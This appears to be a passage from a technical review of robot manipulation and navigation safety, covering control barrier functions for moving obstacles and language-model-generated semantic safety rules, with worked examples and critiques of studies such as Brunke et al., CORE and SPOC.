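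| Optical flow of Agarwal and Raghunathan | 0.25 s | 25 mm | 50 cm |
| Naming and detecting afresh | 1.6 s | 16 cm | 3.2 m |

A hand reaching across a table can easily move at 1 m/s. Keeping 50 cm from everything that might move that fast would leave a tabletop arm almost nowhere to work. Safari and Hoagg note more generally that if the distance is too large, the safe region is empty, so slow sensors limit how fast the surroundings may change.

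Even a new estimate can be wrong. Robust constraints tolerate errors up to a known maximum, and *Observer-Based Environment Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safety-critical Control with Dynamic Obstacles* (2024) applies this idea to moving obstacles. In the 300 mm escape, optical flow placed the hazard about 49 mm from its true position, and its worst error could be much larger. In 6 of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. No reasonable error bound would cover this kind of error.

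The hazard's velocity needs its own term in the barrier condition. Wilkinson and colleagues write the condition as

$$\nabla h\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t} \;\ge\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\partial h/\partial t$ is the rate at which $h$ changes because the obstacle moves. In the example of the gripper and the box, suppose the box slides towards the gripper at 0.1 m/s. The speed limit then becomes $u \le 2h - 0.1$, which starts at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s and turns into a retreat once $h$ falls below 0.05 m. Without the extra term, the filter would lose the whole 5 cm margin, as it does when an unmodelled force pushes the gripper at the same speed.

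When an obstacle approaches at speed $v$, a filter without this term lets $h$ fall to $-v/\gamma$. With Agarwal and Raghunathan's gain of 10 and speed of 50 mm/s, that is only 5 mm below zero, so the missing term probably caused few of their collisions. At 0.5 m/s, it would be 5 cm below zero. KNOWS also omits the term. Its constraint accounts for the gripper's movement during a step but not the obstacle's.

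Accounting for an obstacle's motion in the constraint doesn't help if the robot can't get out of the way. *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (2023) finds that a vehicle has a safe speed relative to an obstacle only if it can move at least as fast as the obstacle. The same limit applies to an arm that has to back away from a thrown ball.

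Extra ellipsoids alone would not protect the upper arm, because the filter corrects the gripper's motion and a lower-level controller chooses the joint motions. A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its gripper stays still, so the filter can only predict where the forearm and elbow will go. A guarantee for the whole arm would need a filter that commands the joints directly, as Wilkinson and colleagues' does. They place sample points all over the arm's surface and enlarge the obstacles by the spacing between the points, which also protects the surface between them.

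There is a smaller gap between one command and the next, for which Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, propose several remedies. One of them needs an extra margin of at least

$$\delta = \tfrac12\,T^2\,\eta ,$$

where $T$ is now the time between commands and $\eta$ bounds how fast the approach to the obstacle can accelerate while the command stays the same. For a gripper 0.6 m from a single joint that turns at up to 1 radian per second, near a flat surface, $\eta$ is 0.6 m/s². With a command every 0.05 seconds, the margin is less than a millimetre.

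The most serious gap appears when the quadratic program has no solution. Agarwal and Raghunathan's software then executes the policy's nominal command and logs the event, so the arm loses its protection when the constraints conflict, for example when the hazard has it hemmed in. KNOWS makes an emergency stop instead, which is better, though a moving hazard can still hit a stationary arm. A guarantee would require a backup controller that provably keeps the arm safe when started from any state in a known set, and a filter that keeps the arm in that set. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) works out such a set for a controller that updates at fixed intervals. For a moving hazard, the set would also have to account for everywhere the hazard could go next.

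### Objects that arrive later

Tracking keeps existing constraints current but doesn't create new ones. KNOWS makes its list of objects when the task begins, and Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter chooses its one hazard then. If the segmentation model misses a glass, or the vision-language model names something else, the glass has no ellipsoid to track. If somebody puts down a glass halfway through the task, neither the glass nor the person's hand has an ellipsoid.

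A filter can account for new objects if it keeps updating its map of the scene from sensor data. In Wilkinson and colleagues' map, the probability that a cell is occupied rises when a sensor detects a surface there and falls when the sensor's line of sight passes through it. The map therefore adds a new glass and removes it after someone takes it away. The map and the barrier function update 40 times a second, and the filter runs 150 times a second using their latest versions. In a continuous trial on a physical Franka arm, the robot twice picked up a banana and put it in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. It paused when they were in the way and continued when the space was clear.

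Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, also work from live depth data. Their program, NUDGE, computes the distance from every part of the arm to the nearest surface and shifts the policy's planned actions away from anything too close while the policy is still generating them. This adds 2.5 milliseconds to each sequence of actions. In 200 simulated episodes with stationary boxes, NUDGE cut the share with a collision from 54% to 2.5% and raised the share that reached the goal without a collision from 37% to 71.5%.

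NUDGE penalises getting close to obstacles but does not forbid it, so it cannot guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. RAIL, a filter that replaces any unsafe sequence of actions with a safe stop, had no collisions in the same test but reached the goal in only 37.5% of episodes. Both NUDGE and the occupancy map need a sensor to detect a new object's surface, so a clear drinking glass could go unprotected.

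## Generating safety rules offline with a language model

Collision constraints don't stop a robot from carrying a full cup over a laptop or putting a metal cup in a microwave, because the danger comes from what the objects are, not from contact with the robot. Roboticists call the constraints needed to prevent such actions semantic constraints.

Tölle and colleagues proposed using a language model to write safety rules before the robot starts, so that the model's slow responses don't delay the control loop.

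### When experts wrote the rules

Earlier systems left the rules to people. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, added a checking program to robots whose plans come from a language model. An expert writes each rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time, and the expert checks the formula. "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" becomes

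$$\neg\,\text{grabbed}(\text{pie})\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{in}(\text{fish},\text{fridge}),$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The program follows the robot's progress through the formulas and rejects any action that would break one. It then explains the violation to the planner, which tries again.

In simulated household tasks with up to five rules, the robot broke none of them when experts had checked the formulas. Without the check, it obeyed all the rules in 94% of runs, and in 84% of runs in a simpler navigation test. When Yang and colleagues only put the rules in the planner's instructions, it obeyed them in 56% of runs in both tests. A physical Spot robot with up to ten rules obeyed them in 100% of runs with the formulas and 34% with the rules only in the instructions.

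These results are good evidence for enforcing rules outside the language model. But people supplied every rule, and the rules govern whole actions such as "grab the book", not the path of a cup through the air.

### From a label to a region over the laptop

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, had a language model supply the rules and converted them into control barrier functions. Their system prepares the constraints in three steps:

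1. It builds a semantic map, a three-dimensional model of the scene in which every object has a label. A segmentation model outlines the objects in 50 to 200 colour and depth images, and software merges the outlines into one cloud of points per object. Each object gets the best-matching label from a list of 200 categories.
2. The language model GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one other object. It answers whether a given spatial relation between the two is unsafe, whether the robot should be cautious near the other object, and whether the held object may rotate. The system considers 12 relations, including "above", "under" and "around".
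3. For each unsafe relation, the software fits a region that the gripper must not enter.

If the robot holds a cup of water near a laptop, the answers are "above" for the unsafe relation, "caution" for the behaviour and "constrained rotation" for the pose. If it holds a dry sponge, it may pass over the laptop.

To turn "no liquid above electronics" into a region, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets. The shape is a superquadric, which can look like anything from an ellipsoid to a box with rounded edges. With one choice of its parameters, the barrier function is

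$$h = \Big(\frac{x}{a}\Big)^4 + \Big(\frac{y}{b}\Big)^4 + \Big(\frac{z}{c}\Big)^4 - 1 ,$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the column, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are half the column's width, depth and height. Inside the column, $h$ is negative.

Suppose the laptop measures 36 by 26 cm and the column leaves 2 cm on each side, so $a$ is 0.20 m and $b$ is 0.15 m. The gripper approaches from the side at the column's mid-height, where $y$ and $z$ are zero. At $x=0.30$ m, $h$ is 4.06 and the robot may continue. At $x=0.20$ m, $h$ is zero and the robot must stop, even if the cup is half a metre above the keyboard with nothing in its way.

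The caution setting changes how fast the gripper may approach the column. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used $\alpha(h)=h^2$ normally and $\tfrac14 h^2$ for caution. In the laptop example, the normal limit would be 24 cm/s when the gripper is 10 cm from the column and 0.8 cm/s when it is 2 cm away. With the caution setting, both limits would be a quarter as high.

The conversion can lose part of the rule. The example's column has rounded edges, and $h$ is 0.22 directly above a corner of the laptop, so the filter would let the gripper hold water there. The constraint also applies to only a single point on the gripper, while the cup extends several centimetres around that point. A designer could fix both problems with a larger column.

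The rule about rotation is weaker still, because the filter doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright. Brunke and colleagues found that a hard limit could leave the quadratic program without a solution, so they instead added a penalty for tilting to the quantity the program minimises. The penalty cut the median rotation speed by 75% compared with the sponge.

### Obeying the generated rules

In the main test, people steered a Franka arm by remote control through three scenes, five times for each object it held. The table gives the average percentage of time steps in which the arm violated any constraint, whether on semantics, collisions or its own joints.

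| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4 | 65.0 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2 | 51.3 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3 | 49.9 | 0 |
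| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1 | 30.9 | 0 |

The same filter then corrected learned policies in a kitchen. It kept a metal cup out of a microwave, a spray can and a plastic box off a stove, a fork away from a power strip, and a water bottle away from an egg. With the collision filter alone, the arm entered the forbidden regions. In a small user study, people moved 132 bottles an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

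The zero violation counts cover only the rules that GPT-4o wrote, so breaking a rule it left out would not count as a violation. Nothing in the scenes moved except what the robot moved, so no constraint became outdated.

### How often the list is complete

Brunke and colleagues tested the lists separately, on a dataset of more than 50 semantic constraints with known answers. They measured recall, the share of needed constraints that GPT-4o found, and precision, the share of its constraints that were needed. Asking for all the constraints at once gave 78% recall and 29% precision. Asking about one relation with one object at a time raised recall to 99% and precision to 60%.

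So GPT-4o recognised many hazards when asked about them separately, but left them out when asked for a full list. But the 99% is probably too high for a new kitchen, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well on this dataset.

Small error rates add up over a whole list. If a task needs 10 rules and the model finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it finds them all is

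$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 .$$

In the other 65% of tasks, at least one rule is missing. The table shows how the chance of a complete list depends on recall and the number of rules.

| Chance of finding each rule | 5 rules needed | 10 rules needed | 20 rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

As with the perception steps in AEGIS, the errors may not be independent. When each of 10 rules has a 90% chance of being included, up to 90% of lists could be complete if the errors cluster in the same few tasks, but none would be complete if every list lacked exactly one rule.

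Brunke and colleagues ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, a majority of three would raise the chance of including each needed rule from 90% to 97%, and the chance of a complete list to 75%. Enforcing a rule if at least one of the three answers included it would raise the chance of a complete list to 99%, but would add more unnecessary rules.

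Repeating a question doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer each time, and it doesn't reveal hazards that the questions leave out. Each question concerns only the held object and one other, so none covers a cord looped around a pitcher's handle. And if the 200 categories don't include hearing aids, the map gives a hearing aid on the table the most similar available label, and GPT-4o answers questions about the wrong object.

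### Rules that nobody stated

Models do much worse when they have to notice hazards while planning something else. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 25 household jobs in a simulator, five for each of five hazards: fire, fluid, injury, object damage and pollution. The model chose one action at a time and could go only to objects it had already seen. One version of the instructions stated the safety constraints, and the other gave only the job.

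Over three runs, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 24% of cases when the constraints were stated and in none when they were implicit. Results were similar across a larger set of models, where the best, o4-mini, succeeded in 28% of cases with stated constraints and 1.3% with implicit ones.

Success meant finishing the whole job without breaking a constraint, so an agent that never found the bread failed even if it broke none. GPT-5-mini reached 39% of its sub-goals when the constraints were stated and 21% when they were implicit. The 24% therefore understates how often it obeyed the rules. Some constraints also contain details that nobody could infer, such as a requirement to close a tap within three steps.

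Kim and colleagues did not ask the models to list the hazards before acting, so their result doesn't contradict the 99% recall that Brunke and colleagues reported. Together, the two studies suggest that a designer should use specific questions to have the model write the rules in a separate step, instead of relying on it to avoid hazards while it plans. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may be better at both writing rules and planning safely.

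### Storing rules and choosing among them

A designer can also keep the rules from earlier tasks and reuse them. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains a library of written rules, called a constraint space. For each task, the system has to decide which rules apply. For example, a rule about liquids and electronics applies when a laptop is beside a cup but not when the cup is alone on the table, even though the instruction mentions a cup in both cases.

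First, GPT-5.5 describes the camera image in words. A small neural network then converts the task and description into a vector $w$ and a number $b$, and each rule $i$ into a vector $x_i$. The system selects the rule if

$$d_i = \frac{x_i\cdot w + b}{\lVert w\rVert} > 0 .$$

The task defines a boundary in the space of rules, and the rules on the positive side apply. GPT-5.5 plans the task with the selected rules in its prompt. Another model, the Inspector, checks the plan. If the plan fails this check, the Inspector writes a corrected set of rules, including any missing from the library, and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help.

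Wu and colleagues trained the selector on 50 scenes and tested it on 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 candidate rules. The selector found 37.5% of the rules that human annotators had marked as applicable, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were correct. It chose exactly the right set in 4 of the 150 cases. Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of wording was worse, finding 24.3% of the applicable rules and producing no exact matches.

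The safety of the plan therefore depends heavily on the Inspector. After training, the best of three versions correctly passed or failed 97.7% of 390 plans in 30 new scenes. It also restored 98.1% of the missing rules, but this figure pools all 30 scenes, so it doesn't show how many of the lists were complete. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one 67.1% of the time.

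In a harder test, the selector started untrained and the whole system learned as it worked through 50 scenes. Human reviewers judged the final plan both safe and complete in 16 of them. The counts for successive groups of 10 scenes were 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5, too erratic to show that the growing library helped.

No person reads new rules before they enter the library. GPT-5.5 reviews them, but it also describes the scenes and writes the plans, so if it overlooks a power strip in the image, it could overlook the strip again as reviewer. A mistaken rule, once accepted, can affect every later task.

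The rules also remain text. In one of two demonstrations on a physical robot, the planner moved scissors out of the way before placing a roll of tape. It could likewise move a laptop aside before carrying water, but the rules don't constrain the cup's path. Wu and colleagues say their system does not replace motion-level safety control.

### A vocabulary of two constraint types

*Beyond the End-Effector* (Huang, Seita and Bıyık, 2026) simplifies the step from words to geometry by allowing only two kinds of constraint. The constraints protect the gripper's task, such as holding a cup of water, while the robot uses its forearm or wrist for another, such as lifting the handle of a coffee machine.

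The system makes two calls to GPT-5.5. In the first, the model lists the relevant objects, and a segmentation model and depth camera locate them. In the second, it chooses one of two constraint types and fills in the numbers:

- An axis cone keeps one axis of the gripper within a given angle of a given direction. For the cup, the limit is 25 degrees from vertical.
- A position region keeps the gripper inside a sphere or a box. A gripper tied to a short rope, for example, must stay within 20 cm of the rope's anchor.

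The planner measures the violation of an axis cone as

$$c = \max(0,\ \theta-\theta_{\max}),$$

where $\theta$ is the current angle and $\theta_{\max}$ the limit. For a position region, $c$ is the distance outside the region. The planner discards any plan in which $c$ is above zero at one of its waypoints.

To check the generated constraints, Huang and colleagues ran the two calls 20 times for each of five settings. Of the 100 results, 94 were correct, six were too strict and none was too loose. Three of the six centred the rope's sphere on the parked gripper instead of the anchor, and the other three placed a box above the height where the arm had to work. In all six cases the planner would find no plan, so the robot would fail its task without moving unsafely.

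This result is encouraging, but it shows how reliably GPT-5.5 handles five known situations and is little evidence that it can find new hazards. A constraint with correct numbers can also depend on an unstated assumption, such as how full a cup is. If a cup with a radius of 4 cm tilts by 25 degrees, the water rises about 1.9 cm at one side, so a cup filled to within 1 cm of the rim spills without violating the constraint.

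A hazard that neither type can express gets no constraint, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Neither type can limit speed, so the robot can't have a rule to carry a knife slowly. Even "no liquid above electronics" is hard to express, because a position region defines where the gripper must stay, not what it must avoid. The model would have to confine the gripper to a box beside the laptop, which would also rule out harmless positions on the far side.

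Brunke and colleagues' 12 relations can express the laptop rule directly, but each additional relation means more questions and more chances of an unnecessary rule. Huang and colleagues instead told GPT-5.5 to write as few constraints as possible, normally one. This keeps the planner from getting stuck but risks missing a second hazard. They also make no guarantee about people near the robot.

Preparing a single plan took 34.6 seconds, including 25.6 for the two calls.

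### Constitutions in plain language

Written rules can cover hazards that are hard to represent as a shape. In the Google DeepMind project *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated "constitutions", lists of rules that go into the prompt of the model controlling a robot.

One method began with ordinary images from homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous addition to each image, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One image with a chainsaw led to a rule never to point a running chainsaw at any living being. To merge thousands of these rules into one list, a program considered them one at a time and added each rule only if the list didn't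 already cover it and adding it created no ethical conflict.

A language model also looks for gaps in the rules by inventing a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amending the rule to handle it. It repeats this until it finds no more such situations. These amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, which was higher than with human-written constitutions or with none.

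These percentages come from ASIMOV, a benchmark that Sermanet and colleagues built from altered images and hospital injury reports. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, so even with the best constitution it disagreed with people on about one instruction in six. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a later benchmark, criticises this kind of test for focusing on whether a robot should accept or refuse.

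Amending the rules also makes them harder to enforce with a safety filter. After about ten rounds, they tend to be general and wordy. "Avoid actions that could cause harm" covers the lamp cord, the hot glass and almost everything else, but no program can turn it into a region of space, so the model has to interpret it again each time.

Models can fail at this even when the rule is specific. For the second version of the benchmark, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) stated a robot's physical limits in the prompt and asked models to point at objects in an image. A typical rule was that each arm could lift 10 kg and both together 20 kg. Across 164 pairs of rule and image, the models pointed at a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

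The leading models did better with text than with video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Jindal and colleagues tested models from September 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Unnecessary rules and human review

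A more cautious model writes more of the needed rules but also more unnecessary ones. At the 60% precision Brunke and colleagues reported, a scene that needs three forbidden columns gets five. If each covers 40 by 30 cm of a 120 by 80 cm table and they don't overlap, the forbidden share of the table rises from 38% to 63%. The robot may then have nowhere to put the cup, and an owner who sees it refuse harmless jobs may switch the filter off.

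A person can catch such mistakes before the robot moves. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should carefully review a constitution before using it, and that theirs are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees. Reviewing rules is also much quicker than writing them. If a kitchen task needs 10 rules, the reviewer would have about 17 to read at the same precision. At one minute each, that takes 17 minutes, compared with 72.5 hours for the full table of 4,350 candidates.

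Reviewers need to check each rule's geometry as well as its wording, because a correctly worded rule can define the wrong region. Drawing each region over the camera image would help, and would probably have exposed the misplaced sphere around the parked gripper.

Missing rules are harder to catch because the reviewer sees only the 17 proposed rules, not the thousands of combinations the model judged harmless. To check those, a reviewer would have to go back to the full table, but could start with the most dangerous objects, such as the stove and the knives. Some hazards become apparent only after the robot has set out, so no one can review rules for them in advance. In Ravichandran and colleagues' simulated trials, rules generated in advance stopped only about 5 of 30 unsafe tasks.

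## Inferring safety rules while the robot operates

Ravichandran and colleagues compared those advance rules with CORE, a system in which a vision-language model writes the rules from camera images as the robot drives. CORE starts with no map or list of hazards. Its prompt describes general categories, such as objects that imply danger nearby and surfaces meant for travel, and the model infers what belongs in each.

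### From a wet-floor sign to a speed limit

Suppose a robot drives along a hospital corridor towards a wet-floor sign. The VLM, Gemma 3 27B, receives a camera image and lists the objects and surfaces that matter. It combines each of them with one of four spatial operators:

- ON covers a surface. The floor is safe to drive on, and grass may not be.
- NEAR covers a solid object that the robot could hit, such as a table.
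- AROUND covers an object and its surroundings, for hazards and for people who need space.
- BETWEEN covers the gaps in a group of objects, such as a row of cones.

For the corridor, the model puts AROUND(wet_floor_sign) on its unsafe list and ON(floor) on its safe list, with a short justification. If several signs stood in a row across the corridor, it should use BETWEEN instead. The prompt has the model judge the arrangement because a row of cones can close off an area, while scattered cones do not.

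A segmentation model then outlines the sign and the floor in the image. CORE widens the outline of the sign and subtracts every unsafe region from the safe ones:

$$I_{\text{safe}} = \Big(\bigcup_j I_j^{\text{safe}}\Big)\setminus\Big(\bigcup_k I_k^{\text{unsafe}}\Big).$$

The floor beside the sign is in both lists, so it counts as unsafe.

Depth measurements turn the pixels into points in space, and CORE sorts these points into a floor plan with cells 20 cm wide. Each cell keeps a running count of its safe and unsafe points, from which CORE estimates the probability that the cell is safe:

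$$p = \frac{n^{\text{safe}}}{n^{\text{safe}}+n^{\text{unsafe}}} .$$

The robot may enter a cell if $p$ is at least 0.5. Suppose each update adds 40 points to a cell beside the sign. After one update that recognises the sign, $p$ is zero. If the next update misses the sign, the cell gains 40 safe points and $p$ rises to 0.5, which reopens the cell. After ten correct updates, the cell would stay closed through nine misses, but it would also stay closed for a while after a cleaner removed the sign.

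The barrier function $h$ is the distance from the robot to the nearest edge of the safe area, and is negative when the robot is outside that area. CORE uses a gain of 0.25, so the robot may approach the edge at no more than $0.25h$. If the robot is approaching at CORE's top speed of 0.35 m/s, the filter starts to slow it 1.4 m from the edge, and at 0.4 m allows only 0.1 m/s.

CORE widens the sign's outline by a fixed number of pixels, so the size of the buffer depends on how far away the robot was when it saw the sign rather than on how far the water has spread. The widening uses a 50-pixel dilation kernel, which normally adds 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera, that is about 27 cm if the sign is 3 m away and 64 cm if it is 7 m away.

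### What knowing the site is worth

In the six unsafe simulated tasks, heading for the goal would take the robot through a line of cones in a warehouse, within a metre of a working forklift, past a wet-floor sign, close to a person, over a kerb or across grass. Six safe tasks tested whether the filter would interfere unnecessarily. Each method ran all 12 tasks five times from different starting positions, for a total of 60 trials per method. Every method used the same type of barrier filter.

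| Source of the rules | Success on unsafe tasks | Success on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True rules, given in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Language model, before deployment | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| None, obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The language model had general safety instructions but had never seen the site, so its rules were generic, such as avoiding anything that indicates a hazard. They worked only in obvious cases, such as a prominent sign. Writing the rules in advance did not cause this failure, because the true rules were also written in advance and did best.

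Ravichandran and colleagues did not test an offline model that had seen the site, so the comparison doesn't show how well a good offline method would do. Brunke and colleagues' system scans a scene before it writes the rules, and a similar scan of the warehouse would probably have detected the cones. It would not have detected a wet-floor sign that a cleaner put out an hour later, and a system like CORE has a real advantage in such cases.

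The sample is also small. The 30 unsafe trials are six situations repeated five times each, so the language model's five successes could all come from one situation. The results for CORE and the true rules differ by one trial. Ravichandran and colleagues also chose the scenes, so 93.3% does not estimate how often CORE would handle hazards in a working hospital.

CORE failed three times in the 60 trials. In two of them, the VLM supplied a needed rule too late. In one of these, it correctly listed a trash can and a table but reported no hazards, although the wet-floor sign was visible in the image. It found the sign in the other four trials of that task. In the third failure, errors in the depth data created a "ghost" obstacle that blocked a safe route.

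In laboratory tests on a real Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe tasks and 13 of 15 unsafe tasks (86.6% each). One of the four failures came from a VLM rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route. The other three came from constraints in the wrong place and misdetected objects, which better rules would not have fixed. Spot's depth camera gives sparse and noisy readings, so the researchers used a neural network to estimate depth from the colour image and scaled the result to match the camera.

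### A bound on missed hazards

Ravichandran and colleagues prove a theorem about how often CORE will fail to recognise a danger before the robot enters it. Let $r$ be the distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe area that it has not yet detected, and define

$$D = \frac{c}{r+\ell},$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. $D$ grows as the robot gets closer to an undetected danger and equals $c/\ell$ when it arrives. Each new image gives the VLM another chance to find nearby dangers, which lowers the expected value of $D$. The theorem says that if the robot gathers enough observations to keep

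$$\mathbb{E}[D] \le \frac{c\,(\delta-\gamma)}{\ell},$$

then the probability that it ever enters an unsafe area is at most $\delta$. The term $\gamma$ is the part of the risk set aside for places where the VLM cannot recognise the danger at all.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to a non-negative quantity that does not grow on average. If such a quantity starts at a tenth of some level, it has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching it. Ravichandran and colleagues use $c=1$ and $\ell=0.1$, so $D$ is 0.24 when the undetected danger is 4 m away and rises to 10 on arrival. To keep the risk at 10% with $\gamma=0$, the expected value of $D$ must stay at or below 1.

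To apply the theorem, a designer must know how likely the VLM is to detect a danger at each distance. The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B on 100 images from their experimental set-up, and it predicted unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. To be cautious, they assumed a rate of 75% that falls very slightly with distance. Under these assumptions, the theorem certifies that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will be safe. They cite CORE's 93% success on unsafe tasks in simulation as support.

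That support is weak, because 28 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 99%. The calibration images also come from the same set-up as the trials, so the 75% figure may not hold in a different building. The calibration measures only whether the VLM names the right regions. It leaves out errors in placing them on the map, which caused most of the failures on Spot.

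The certificate also depends heavily on $\gamma$. The main text says that a third of the allowed risk was allocated to $\gamma$, but the appendix derives the certificate with $\gamma = 0$ and says this is not conservative. Setting $\gamma = 0$ assumes that the VLM has a 75% chance of finding any given danger, and that a danger missed in one image may be found in the next. If the VLM instead finds every danger in 75% of places and none in the rest, more images don't help, and the appendix notes that the guarantee would fall to 75% of journeys.

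### How fast the robot can go

The number of answers the robot gets before it reaches a danger at distance $R$ is

$$n = \frac{R}{vT},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $T$ is the time the model needs for one answer. The certificate assumes a distance of 4 m, a speed of 0.35 m/s and a delay of about 3 seconds, which gives three complete answers. But the measured response time was 4.1 seconds, which gives only two.

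If each answer independently has a 75% chance of including the danger, the chance that every answer misses it is 25% with one answer, 6.3% with two and 1.6% with three. A robot that moves faster than about 1 m/s gets less than one answer per 4 m, so it could reach the danger before the model responds. Placing the regions on the map takes another 0.75 seconds on average, which lowers this limit to about 0.8 m/s, slower than people walk.

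A smaller model responds faster but makes more mistakes. The table shows Ravichandran and colleagues' measurements on the 100 images, with the last two columns calculated from the response times.

| Model | Unsafe regions correct | Response time | Distance covered at 0.35 m/s | Speed that gives one answer per 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s | 0.8 m | 1.8 m/s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 4.1 s | 1.4 m | 1.0 m/s |
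| Llava 34B | 56% | 6.0 s | 2.1 m | 0.7 m/s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 26.6 s | 9.3 m | 0.15 m/s |

While the robot travels 4 m at 0.35 m/s, the smaller Gemma model would give five answers and the larger one would give two. If errors were independent, the smaller model would miss a danger in all five answers only 0.4% of the time, and the larger model would miss it in both answers 2.3% of the time. If a model repeats the same mistake while the scene looks the same, the smaller model would miss 33% of dangers and the larger one 15%. CORE's two VLM failures in simulation fall between these extremes, since the model corrected itself but not quickly enough. A designer would have to measure how often errors persist from one image to the next before choosing between the models.

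Stopping the larger model from writing out its reasoning also cut its response time to 2.8 seconds, but its accuracy fell from 85% to 77% on unsafe regions and from 91% to 61% on safe ones.

CORE is also limited by the range of depth measurements it uses. It discards those beyond 7 m, which are unreliable, and those within 3 m, because a close object can block the view and mislead the VLM. If somebody puts a wet-floor sign 2 m in front of the robot, CORE adds nothing to the map, however fast the model responds.

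### Rules from people nearby

Some rules depend on what the owner wants, so a model can't infer them from an image. For example, an expensive rug looks like a floor covering that a robot may cross. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), while the robot drives, a person tells it what to avoid, for example "Don't drive over the rug". An object detector draws a box around the rug in the camera image, and software projects that box onto the floor plan as a forbidden zone.

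The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes every state from which the robot would enter a forbidden zone whatever it did, accounting for disturbances of limited size. The filter lets the planner control the robot until the robot reaches the edge of this set of states, then takes over and steers it away. The computation is slow, so when a new zone is added, the program starts from its previous solution and changes only the parts the zone affects.

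Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated homes and on a small wheeled robot that had to avoid an area behind caution tape. The system obeyed the rule in all three tests. A planner given the same forbidden zones but no filter failed each time, by hitting an obstacle or crossing the zone. On the real robot, obeying the rule lengthened the journey from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds.

The person has to give the command early enough for the robot to avoid the forbidden zone. In one simulated home, the update took 3 seconds. When the command came 12 seconds into the journey, the robot could not stay completely out of the zone, and the filter could only get it out as fast as possible. The command's wording also affects the size of the zone. "Floormat and weights" produced a zone with 0.83 times the correct area, while "exercise station" produced one with 4.04 times the correct area, which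 covered most of the room.

*From Words to Safety* handles more kinds of instruction. In this work, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) have GPT-4o translate each instruction into a template with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. A rule to move slowly near the sofa then becomes, in simplified form,

$$\max(d-b,\ v_{\max}-v) > 0,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the sofa, $b$ is the distance that counts as near, $v$ is the robot's speed and $v_{\max}$ is the limit. The robot satisfies the rule if it is far from the sofa or moving slowly.

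To enforce the rules, the filter simulates 50 random sequences of commands, refines the best one and uses it as a backup. If the planner's command would reduce the safety margin too much, the filter replaces it. Feng and colleagues ran each instruction five times in simulation.

| Type of instruction | Example | Rule obeyed | Rule obeyed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position relative to an object | Avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 92% |
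| Distance | Stay away from chairs | 100% | 80% |
| Speed | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 90% |
| Combination | Avoid table, move slowly on carpet | 93% | 73% |
| Vague intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 100% | 60% |

Vague instructions mainly kept the robot from finishing its task, because it ran out of time when the forbidden area was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner. GPT-4o translated instructions correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, which is better than translating them incorrectly.

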